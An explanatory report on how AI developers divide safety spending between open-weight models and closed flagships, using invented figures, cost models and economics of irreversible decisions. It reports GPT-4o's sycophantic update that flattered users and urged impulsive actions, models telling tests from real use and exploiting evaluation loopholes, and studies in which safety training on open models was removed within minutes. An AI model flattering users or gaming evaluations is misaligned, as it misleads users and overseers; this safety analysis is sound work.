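# Do Open-Weight AI Releases Get More or Less Safety Spending Than Closed Flagship Models?

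## What counts as safety spending on an open or a closed model?

An AI company may publish one model for anyone to download and charge for access to another, stronger one. The company has a reason to spend more on the downloadable model's safety before release, because it can never take the model back, but also a reason to spend less, because it earns little from downloads directly.

A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions of them until the model produces useful text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose weights the public can download, even if the licence forbids some uses. A closed model's weights stay on servers run by the developer or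 one of its partners, and users send requests to those servers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats release as a spectrum from internal use only to full publication of weights, data and code, and puts the critical boundary where the weights become public.

A developer's flagship is the closed model that brings in most of its AI revenue or runs its main products. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon are mixed-release developers, meaning they publish the weights of some models but keep their strongest ones closed. They are the most useful developers for comparing budgets because the same management decides how much safety work each model gets. Comparing a company that publishes all its models' weights with one that publishes none would mix the effect of openness with the other differences between the companies.

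### What the money buys

Safety money pays for staff time and computing, and nearly every kind of safety work needs some of both. Before release, a developer can filter the training data, for instance by removing texts on biological weapons, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. It can test for dangerous capabilities, for which Zhang lists three methods: automated assessments, red-teaming (experts attack the model by hand) and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a risky task with the model's help. The developer can also pay outside reviewers or offer bounties to outsiders who find faults, though a bounty programme may well continue after launch.

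Few cost figures are available for these items, but Casper and colleagues report that a multi-stage data filter needed less than 1% of the computing later used to train the model. The filter also removed many harmless documents. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter did not work, and may then have to train the model again from scratch. The cost of filtering could therefore be negligible or as high as that of a second training run.

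Post-release safety work covers misuse monitoring, filters on requests and answers, account bans, patches and incident response. For a closed model, this work continues as long as the model is in service, and much of it grows with use because the filters check every request.

An open release rules out most of that second list. As Casper and colleagues explain, anyone running the weights can easily switch off an external filter. The developer can't centrally monitor for misuse, check who its customers are or enforce its rules, and it can't patch or withdraw copies that people already have. When outside evaluators found that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, was excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which Casper and colleagues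 put at over 3 million downloads a month.

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can still publish a safer version and hope that people switch, supply filters along with the weights, or trace modified copies as they spread. If it also hosts the model on its own servers, it can monitor that service. But a small post-release budget for an open model is mostly a consequence of releasing the weights, so it would be unfair to read it as neglect.

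Work before and after release is also harder to separate when a closed model later becomes open. Meta sold access to Muse Spark before it released the weights. Monitoring the service after its launch was also, in effect, pre-release work for the weights.

### Four meanings of "more"

The claim that flagships get more safety spending than open models could refer to any of four quantities: the lifetime total, the part spent before release, spending relative to the model's capabilities, or spending relative to its revenue. The figures below are invented and describe a company with one open model and one closed flagship.

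| | Open model | Flagship | Which gets more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release safety work | $30 million | $25 million | Open model |
| Post-release safety work | $2 million | $75 million | Flagship |
| Lifetime safety spending | $32 million | $100 million | Flagship |
| Capability score | 50 | 100 | |
| Lifetime revenue | $40 million | $5 billion | |
| Lifetime safety spending per capability point | $0.64 million | $1 million | Flagship |
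| Lifetime safety spending per dollar of revenue | 80 cents | 2 cents | Open model |

In this table, which model gets more safety spending depends on the measure. The flagship gets more in total over its lifetime and per capability point, while the open model gets more for pre-release work and per dollar earned.

The right figure depends on the argument. If the worry is that a release can't be undone, what matters is the safety work done beforehand, so pre-release spending is the natural test. Lifetime spending is a poor test because an open model's total is nearly complete on the day of release, while a flagship's keeps growing until the company retires it.

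Capability matters because a weak model can do less harm and arguably needs less testing. But spending per capability point is an unreliable measure, since a model that scores twice as high may be far more than twice as dangerous, or no more dangerous at all. The result also depends on which spending is counted. Pre-release spending per capability point is $0.6 million for the open model and $0.25 million for the flagship, which reverses the ranking in the table.

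Measuring safety spending as a share of revenue is relevant to the commercial argument, but it makes spending on any model that earns little look generous. Even a token sum spent on a free model with no revenue would give an infinite ratio. Accounting rules also distort the measure. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models through cloud partners such as Amazon and Microsoft, but they record the revenue differently, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic counts all of the revenue, then pays for the computing and gives the partner a share. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the computing. If each company made $100 of such sales and spent $2 on safety, that spending would be 2% of revenue under Anthropic's method and 10% under OpenAI's.

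### What developers disclose

Public figures on safety spending tend to cover whole companies rather than individual models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures that would let the public follow work inside the leading developers, including how they allocate computing. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic argues for measuring computing because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

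The 6% is an actual figure, which most discussion of the subject lacks, but it covers a single week and the whole company. It leaves out salaries and reviewers' fees, and probably also the filters that run on customers' requests, since serving customers is not research. OpenAI says that new safety monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. That percentage is an overhead, while the 6% is a share of a research budget, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI spends three times as much.

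Financial accounts help even less. The research group Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research computing, other computing, staff and a remainder. The breakdown has no safety category, and for Anthropic it does not even separate staff costs from the rest. Model cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and safety tests, do not fill the gap either. Casper and colleagues complain that the cards often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing the filtering took.

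The press does not seem to have reported any developer's safety budget for a single model, though company reports from OpenAI, Google, Meta or Amazon, or the accounts in Anthropic's prospectus, might contain one. According to Zhang, California's SB 53 requires developers to share their governance and risk-mitigation practices, and the EU's AI Act imposes documentation and transparency duties, but a developer can describe a practice in full without saying what it cost. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, was still urging companies in December to publish how much computing they used to train each model. Without that number, an outsider who learned how much computing went into a model's safety work could not express it as a share of the model's training computing.

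*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system that would produce much better data. Each company would log all its computing in hours of chip use, and the sample log has columns for the model involved and the type of work, including monitoring. The log is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but it could also show much of what a company spends on safety computing. It would still not settle how to split that spending between models. The sample has a separate entry for what looks like a misuse classifier, a small model that detects abuse, and somebody would have to decide how to divide its hours among the products it protects.

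### Four proxies for the missing budgets

Outsiders therefore use proxies for the spending they cannot see. The easiest to collect is the number of safety tests a developer reports. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer could therefore run more tests than last year, report all of them honestly and still learn less about the model.

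Outside review is harder to fake because a second organisation puts its name to the result, but the developer may control what readers see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is unusually frank about this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers still can't judge how thorough the work was.

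Delays look like the most expensive signal, because waiting can cost a company sales. In November 2026 Anthropic put off training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards, according to PBS News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The length of the delay doesn't show how much was spent on safety, because a large team might work on safety throughout, or a small one might wait for a single result. Companies also delay work for reasons unrelated to safety.

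Statements by executives are the easiest evidence to produce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The claim may be true, but it gives no amount, so a reader cannot tell whether the sacrifice was large or small. Statements are better evidence when they describe specific work that others can check.

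### Costs that belong to no single model

Even if a developer published its accounts, how it split safety spending between an open model and a flagship would partly be a matter of convention, because the two share so much.

The way a company divides shared costs can change the comparison even when the safety work is the same. For example, a suite of tests for dangerous capabilities might cost $10 million to build and $500,000 to run on each model (these figures are also invented). The company builds it for the flagship and later runs it on the open model. If the company assigns the full construction cost to the first model tested, the flagship's total is $10.5 million and the open model's is $500,000, a ratio of 21 to 1. If it splits the construction cost equally, each model's total is $5.5 million. If it divides the cost in proportion to revenue, using the revenues in the table above, the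 open model's total is about $580,000. If the open model had come out first, its total under the first method would have been $10.5 million.

One method is to count only what the developer would have saved by not releasing the open model. That gives $500,000, which is the right number for someone deciding whether to release it. But this method will nearly always make safety spending on the second model look low, however well tested that model is. The method works best for costs that clearly belong to one release, such as OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before publishing the weights.

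Other safety work is hard to assign to a particular model. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September to free resources for another of its safety goals, "Leveling up across the board". Both are company-wide efforts, so the share of their cost assigned to any one model would depend on the accounting rule used.

The line between safety and ordinary development is also blurred. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. In the simulations, the developer gives up little by committing early to a fixed share for safety, unless safety work also advances capability. In practice, some of it probably does. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to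 sell, and a company could book the cost under either heading. Dean and Larsen devote a supplement of their proposal to where capability research ends. Two developers that drew that line in different places could report very different safety budgets for the same work.

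## Why would a release that cannot be undone call for more safety work beforehand?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has little control over how long people keep using copies that contain a flaw. The same flaw can therefore do much more harm than in a closed model, where the harm ends when the developer fixes it, so it is worth spending more to catch it before release. This argument is sound if safety work still protects a model after other people have altered it, but often it doesn't.

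### The GPT-4o rollback

The developer of a closed model can repair it after launch, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

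OpenAI's tests before launch had missed the model's sycophancy, which none of them measured. The automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in a small trial liked the update. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

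OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems that its evaluations miss. This is a workable way to find some faults in a closed model, because the developer can act on what it finds.

The harm from a flaw also depends on how many people use the model, so a short-lived flaw in a flagship can easily do more harm than a permanent one in an open model that few people use. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of its sycophancy flaw, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If all of them were exposed to the flaw over about five days, the total exposure was roughly 360 million user-weeks. An open model with 3 million weekly users would take more than two years to reach that total.

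Being unable to undo a release matters most when a few users can do great damage. Most people would happily swap a sycophantic model for a better one, and old open models fall out of use as new ones appear, but someone who wants help with a biological weapon will keep the copy that provides it.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) explains why irreversible choices deserve extra caution, using the example of development that damages the environment. A developer who builds on wilderness and later learns that the land was worth more untouched cannot restore it, but one who waits can still build later. So when there is something to learn in the meantime, waiting has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value.

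Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

Publishing weights has the same asymmetry. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are out. Their framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself.

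An example with invented figures shows why waiting can be valuable. Publishing a model would bring its developer $100 million, but there is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw that would cost the developer $500 million. Publishing at once is therefore worth $50 million on average. The developer could instead run the model on its own servers for three months first, which would reduce the benefit of publishing to $80 million. If this trial reveals every serious flaw, the developer publishes in nine cases out of ten and otherwise gets nothing, for an average of $72 million, which is $22 million more than publishing at once.

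If the trial catches only half of the flaws, the average falls to $51 million and waiting is barely worthwhile. If it catches none, the average is $30 million and the developer should publish immediately. The value of a delay therefore depends on how much the developer learns from it. A developer that could withdraw the model would have much less reason to wait, because it could launch at once and learn from real use, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

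Economists have argued about how far the result extends. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, describe it as established for all-or-nothing choices. They argue that it also holds widely in the disputed cases, which are decisions about how much to invest when benefits don't rise in proportion, although Fisher was defending his own earlier work. Publishing weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so the dispute hardly affects it. But the theory supports waiting and learning, which is not quite the same as spending more, since a developer could wait for months and spend very little.

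Some developers hold weights back for a while. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five releases. OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 weights 264 days after announcing the model. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on hosted servers for eleven days before publishing the weights. The weights for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day of the announcement. Eleven days would have been long enough to catch GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI recognised within three days, but is probably too short to reveal a misuse that only a few skilled people would attempt.

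Outsiders may see little of what happens during such a wait. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI companies as choosing between small, reversible patches and rarer releases that are harder to take back. The model predicts that a company publishes less than usual just before a major release. If that is right, silence before a release is only weak evidence that the company is neglecting safety.

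### A simple model of the safety budget

The theory of waiting doesn't establish how much a developer should spend on testing. A small numerical model can give a rough estimate, though all its figures are invented.

A developer spends s million dollars on testing before release. Without any testing, the chance that a serious flaw ships is p0. Testing reduces the chance to p0·exp(−ks), where k describes how effective each million dollars is. If a flaw ships, the developer bears a loss of L million dollars. Its expected total cost is:

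C(s) = s + p0·exp(−ks)·L

Another million dollars of testing is worthwhile as long as it cuts the expected loss by more than a million. The developer should stop when the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar, that is, when k·p0·L·exp(−ks) = 1. Solving for s gives the best spend:

s* = ln(k·p0·L)/k

If k·p0·L is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, and the best spend is zero.

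Suppose p0 is 0.3 and k is 0.2, so each $3.5 million of testing halves the remaining risk. A flaw costs the developer $10 million a day. If the model is closed and the developer can fix the flaw in five days, L is 50 and the best spend is about $5.5 million. If the model is open and the harm continues for fifty days, L is 500 and the best spend is about $17 million.

A tenfold increase in the loss thus only triples the budget, because each further million removes less risk than the one before. The chance that a flaw ships falls from 30% to 10% for the closed model and to 1% for the open one.

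L is the developer's loss, which can be far smaller than the harm to everyone else. Commey states that a private laboratory weighs its profit against only the share of the harm it bears. If publishing the weights makes the harm ten times larger but cuts the developer's share to a tenth of what it was, L and the safety budget stay the same. A fuller model would also count revenue at risk, which could make L larger for the flagship.

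### Safeguards that attackers can strip

The calculation used the same k for both models, which assumes that a million dollars of safety work achieves as much on an open model as on a closed one. The evidence on refusal training is against this assumption.

In May 2026 the *Financial Times* and Alice, an AI safety group, published a test in which they used a publicly available tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3 within minutes (Curry, 2026, *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes*). The altered models then responded to requests about biological weapons and malware. The test measured how well the safeguards held, not how dangerous the models were, since the responses were not necessarily correct or useful.

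In a broader test in August, researchers at Waterloo and FAR.AI, a nonprofit, defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tried, according to University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 US government report, cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 without making the model less capable. Developers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, but Tse and colleagues report that attackers can break some of the best methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

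In the simple model, whether a developer spends less on safety work that achieves less depends on how much it stands to lose. The table shows the best spend for different values of k, with p0 held at 0.3.

| k | Cost of halving the risk | Best spend if L = 50 | Best spend if L = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $3.5 million | $5.5 million | $17 million |
| 0.05 | $14 million | 0 | $40 million |
| 0.018 | $39 million | 0 | $55 million |
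| 0.005 | $139 million | 0 | 0 |

When k falls from 0.2 to 0.05, a developer facing a loss of $500 million should more than double its budget, because it still wants most of the protection, which now costs more. A developer facing a loss of $50 million should stop spending altogether. If k falls far enough, the developer with more to lose should stop too. Attackers' ability to strip safeguards could therefore justify a very large safety budget for an open model or none at all.

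Refusal training may still be worth paying for, because some people who would misuse a model won't bother to alter it. Commey assumes, for illustration, that removable safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, and calculates that a release with safeguards does more good than one with almost none. That figure may be optimistic, since only one skilled person needs to remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can do so and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have trained specifically to disable safeguards. The deterrent effect therefore depends on how easily a casual user can find and run one of those copies.

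### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also choose safety work that is harder to undo. An attacker can quickly bring back an ability that safety training has suppressed, but has to teach the model one it never learned.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about risky biology. They used a list of keywords to find suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of them so that the filter would discard fewer harmless ones. The researchers attacked the finished models by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models given safeguards after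 training, and filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues' figure of less than 1% of training computing comes from this filter, and the full run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

More precise filters may do better still. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion weights.

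Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training steps that pushed the model away from medical text. With both methods, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to make a model with 1 billion weights match an unfiltered one on medicine.

Filtering has a serious gap, however. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. Scrambling the model's internal processing of harmful material helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood further training combined with supplied documents. An attacker who has the missing data can also train the model on it. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Later researchers improved some of its risky abilities by training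 it on the excluded genomes, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

Filtering also doesn't work for every kind of flaw. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can durably remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but does little about simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Filtering would probably not have prevented GPT-4o's sycophancy, which came from how OpenAI trained the model to respond rather than from facts it had learned. Results vary even for knowledge, and one attempt at filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss.

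A developer that releases both open and closed models has to filter its data before training, when it may not yet know whether it will publish the weights. If it trains an unfiltered model for its own service and later decides to publish it, it has probably lost its best chance to filter. Filtering the data for every model as a precaution could weaken the flagship's knowledge of biology or medicine, which paying customers may want.

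### Tests that can stop a release

Attackers can remove an open model's refusals, so keeping the weights private is a more dependable safeguard. Testing before release is especially valuable for open models because it can inform the decision to release the weights, provided that the developer tests the right thing.

Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by the most dangerous version that a well-equipped attacker could make from it. A developer can judge a closed model as customers will use it, with refusals and monitoring in place. Ordinary tests of an open model show only the minimum an attacker could get out of it. To estimate the maximum, the developer has to attack its own model, as OpenAI did when it maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss.

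The framework then sorts models by the risk that remains. If the risk is broadly acceptable even after tampering, the developer publishes the weights. If it is tolerable only with precautions, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group, and finally as published weights. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release. Tse and colleagues also argue that the thresholds should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because there will be no monitoring to catch what the tests miss.

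Such tests protect the public only if a bad result could change the decision to release. If a developer plans to release the model regardless of the results, it might learn a good deal from expensive tests, but they would hardly reduce the chance of releasing a dangerous model, so k would be close to zero in the simple model.

Because an open release cannot be undone, filtering and tests that can stop a release are more useful than refusal training, which an attacker can remove in minutes. Irreversibility therefore affects the kind of safety work an open model needs more than the total cost of that work. Filtering can be cheap, so an open model could get the right safety work and still have a smaller safety budget than a flagship.

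### Marginal risk as a reason to do less

Developers can reasonably do less safety work on some open models when a release adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model prevents little harm.

Tse and colleagues' recommendations take into account that an open release cannot be undone. They call for the most intensive testing when an open model exceeds the best closed ones and standard testing when it matches them. They consider simplified evaluation sufficient for models well below that level.

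In the simple model, counting only marginal risk reduces the loss, L. If nine-tenths of the harm would have happened anyway through substitutes, L falls from 500 to 50. The best level of safety spending then drops from $17 million to $5.5 million when k is 0.2, and from $40 million to zero when k is 0.05.

The claim is also more accurate for some attackers than for others. Commey calculates the capability a release is expected to give someone after t years as q·exp(−λt), where q is the model's usefulness to that person and λ is the rate per year at which they would find a substitute. A well-funded group that would find one in six months on average has a λ of 2, so after a year the release gives it about 14% of the model's full usefulness. A casual attacker with almost no chance of finding a substitute gets nearly all of it, so low marginal risk from foreign intelligence services is weak evidence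 that the risk from amateurs is also low.

Commey reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For an attacker, a stronger closed model may still be a poor substitute for a weaker open one, because the closed model's developer can monitor requests and ban accounts. The availability of stronger closed models may therefore not justify doing less safety work before an open release.

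Small additions also accumulate. If ten successive releases each raise the total risk by 5%, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor, yet the total risk ends up 63% higher. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release. They also note that most current evaluations do not systematically compare a model with the existing alternatives. A developer that claims low marginal risk without this comparison is guessing. A proper comparison would require testing both its own model and the alternatives after tampering.

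## What does a developer lose when one of its models causes harm?

A flaw that a developer can never repair gives it a financial reason to test more only if the resulting harm also costs the developer money. If someone uses downloaded weights to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. The developer loses money only if customers leave, its reputation suffers, or a court or regulator makes it pay. Losing customers is a far bigger threat to a flagship than to an open model. Reputational damage seems to have cost companies little so far, and European liability law is only now starting to cover software that companies give away.

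### How a free model earns money

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and office work, on 1 December 2026. Users can download, run and alter it for free if they follow Amazon's usage rules, according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. Few businesses own the hardware to run a model with 1.1 trillion weights, but Amazon will run it for them at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, sees this as Amazon's advantage over companies that only make models, since Amazon earns money from hosting even when the model is free. Amazon also designs its own chips, so customers who run Ergo on its servers help pay for those too.

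Amazon's executives talk mainly about demand. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of its cloud business, told Fried that the market lacked a capable open model from a trusted American organisation. Many of the leading open models are Chinese. Amazon (2026) adds that customers want to run models on their own hardware or adapt them to their own data.

Whoever runs the model earns the hosting income, even if someone else developed it. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Amazon quickly offered it on its cloud services, as GeekWire reported. Amazon had never offered an OpenAI product before. A developer can use its licence to claim a share. Meta's licence for Llama, its earlier family of open models, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate terms. Meta also took a percentage of what some hosts earned from Llama, according to a filing in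 the copyright case *Kadrey v. Meta* that became public in March 2025. Meta released its latest large open model, Muse Spark Open, in October 2026. The licence has "limited commercial terms" and is free for many developers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), so some of the others presumably pay.

Some of the benefits of releasing a model don't come from selling it. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggests that Nvidia supports open models because they help it sell its hardware and software. On an earnings call in February 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that open releases helped Meta recruit researchers. He also said that Meta can more easily adopt other companies' improvements when they build on its tools.

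A free model can also hurt competitors. Joel Spolsky, a software entrepreneur, observed in 2002 that a company gains when the products people use alongside its own become cheap. Constellation Research makes a similar point about Meta, which makes its money from advertising and can undercut companies that depend on selling access to models.

Zuckerberg made no such commercial argument in his August 2026 Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which defends open models as a way to stop power from concentrating and to keep the United States ahead of China. He describes a separate source of income, in which Meta would offer free versions of its AI to billions of people and auction extra computing to those who want more. PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that the essay never mentions advertising, which accounted for $59.36 billion of Meta's revenue in one quarter.

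The essay also gives a clue to when a developer loses little by opening a model. Zuckerberg writes that even a two-month lead over competitors is "incredibly valuable". In an earlier defence of open models, quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, he had argued that opening any one model gives away no massive advantage. The two claims are consistent if a company waits to publish a model until the model no longer gives it a lead. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had released a stronger version, Muse Spark 1.3, six weeks before it published Muse Spark Open, and had not decided whether to open the stronger version.

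### What the flagships earn

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At the end of November, its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, took in about $17 billion in the third quarter. Its annualized revenue reached $81 billion, according to a company filing cited in Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026), although the two companies have counted their sales differently.

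No comparable figure for gpt-oss seems to be public, and these totals don't separate one closed model from another. But most of the money comes from controlling access. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, writes that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider industry while its rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* describes controlled access as an increasingly important source of revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

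The gap could narrow. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that customers were shifting between expensive models and cheaper open ones. Millward reports that Databricks, whose gateway passes customers' requests to many models, found that open-weight models' share of its token traffic rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. These figures cover only one company's customers, and open models' share of revenue would be smaller than their share of tokens because their tokens cost less. Still, a developer that hosts its own open model has more to lose from a failure than it did a year ago.

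### How future profits protect quality

A company with large future earnings has a reason to be careful even when nobody is checking its work. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained why in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). They considered buyers who cannot judge a product until they have paid for it, and sellers whom no court will punish for breaking a promise. The seller can save money by delivering a worse product than it promised, but if the buyers find out, stop buying and warn others, it loses all the profit it would have made from them later.

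The seller therefore keeps its promise as long as the later profit is worth more than the saving. If the seller makes a profit of π a year, the interest rate is r, and cheating saves g once, the condition is roughly:

π/r > g

Suppose a developer could save $15 million by skipping safety tests that its customers expect, and the interest rate is 10%. If its flagship makes $20 million a year in profit, that future profit is worth $200 million today, and skipping the tests would be foolish. If its open model makes $1 million a year, the future profit is worth $10 million, and the developer would make more money by skipping them.

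Klein and Leffler concluded that customers may have to pay more than a product costs to make, because otherwise the seller would have nothing to lose by cheating them. A developer earns no such margin on a free download, and it may not earn much on hosting either, since any cloud company can offer the same weights at a lower price.

Their result covers only failures that customers mind. Flattery, leaks of private data and faulty code hurt the people who pay for a model. A customer who gets help writing malware has no reason to complain, and the victim was probably never a customer. Even a very profitable flagship may therefore have weak protection against misuse, unless the misuse is bad enough to frighten ordinary customers or make a government intervene.

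Customers may also forgive a lot. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly three times that of a year earlier, even though it had released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o to the public in 2025. Revenue might have grown faster without that episode, but it clearly didn't cause a large and lasting loss of customers.

### Revenue in the simple model

The formula for the best safety budget, from the discussion of irreversible releases, can include these losses:

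s* = ln(k·p0·L)/k

The chance of a flaw, p0, stays at 0.3 and the effectiveness of testing, k, at 0.2. Only L, the developer's loss if a flaw ships, changes. The open model's best spend was about $17 million when its developer bore all $500 million of the harm. If the developer bears only a tenth, L falls to $50 million and the best spend to about $5.5 million.

The flagship, whose flaws the developer can fix within days, also had an L of 50 and so a best spend of $5.5 million. If the failure would also cost the developer $600 million in sales, L rises to 650 and the best spend to about $18.3 million, more than the open model would get even if its developer paid for all the harm.

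The $600 million figure is invented but reasonable. It is 1.2% of a year's sales at OpenAI's November rate, so a failure would cost that much if it drove away about one customer in eighty for a year, assuming all customers spent the same. The result hardly depends on who bears the direct harm. If the developer pays for only a tenth of the flagship's $50 million in direct harm as well, the best spend is still about $18 million.

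Two corrections lower the figure. First, a developer that loses customers stops paying to serve them, so lost revenue overstates the loss. If half of the $600 million would have gone to computing and other costs, L is 350 and the best spend is about $15.2 million. Second, not every failure drives customers away. If only one in ten does, the average loss of sales is $60 million, L is 110 and the best spend is about $9.4 million. In both cases the flagship still gets more than the $5.5 million for an open model whose developer bears a tenth of the harm.

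### Where scarce safety staff go

The commercial argument for doing less safety work on open models is stronger when a company cannot hire all the experts it wants. Few people can attack a model's safeguards or judge its answers about viruses, and a launch date may leave no time to find more. Assigning these experts to a free model takes them away from the one that brings in revenue.

With the figures above, the developer would like to spend $18.3 million on the flagship and $5.5 million on the open model, or $23.8 million in all. Suppose it has only enough qualified people for $15 million of work. It loses least if the last million dollars spent on each model reduces the expected loss by the same amount, which in this formula means cutting the same sum from each budget. The flagship then gets $13.9 million, about a quarter less than planned, and the open model gets $1.1 million, four-fifths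 less. If the developer could manage less than about $12.8 million of work, it would spend nothing on the open model.

A manager who cared about the public as much as about profit might make a similar choice. If the flagship has hundreds of millions of users, a fault that harms one user in a million harms hundreds of people. Some of the work on the flagship may also carry over to open models. Meta, for example, used distillation to train Muse Glimmer, a small open model, on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark. And an expert might prevent more harm by improving safeguards that users can't remove.

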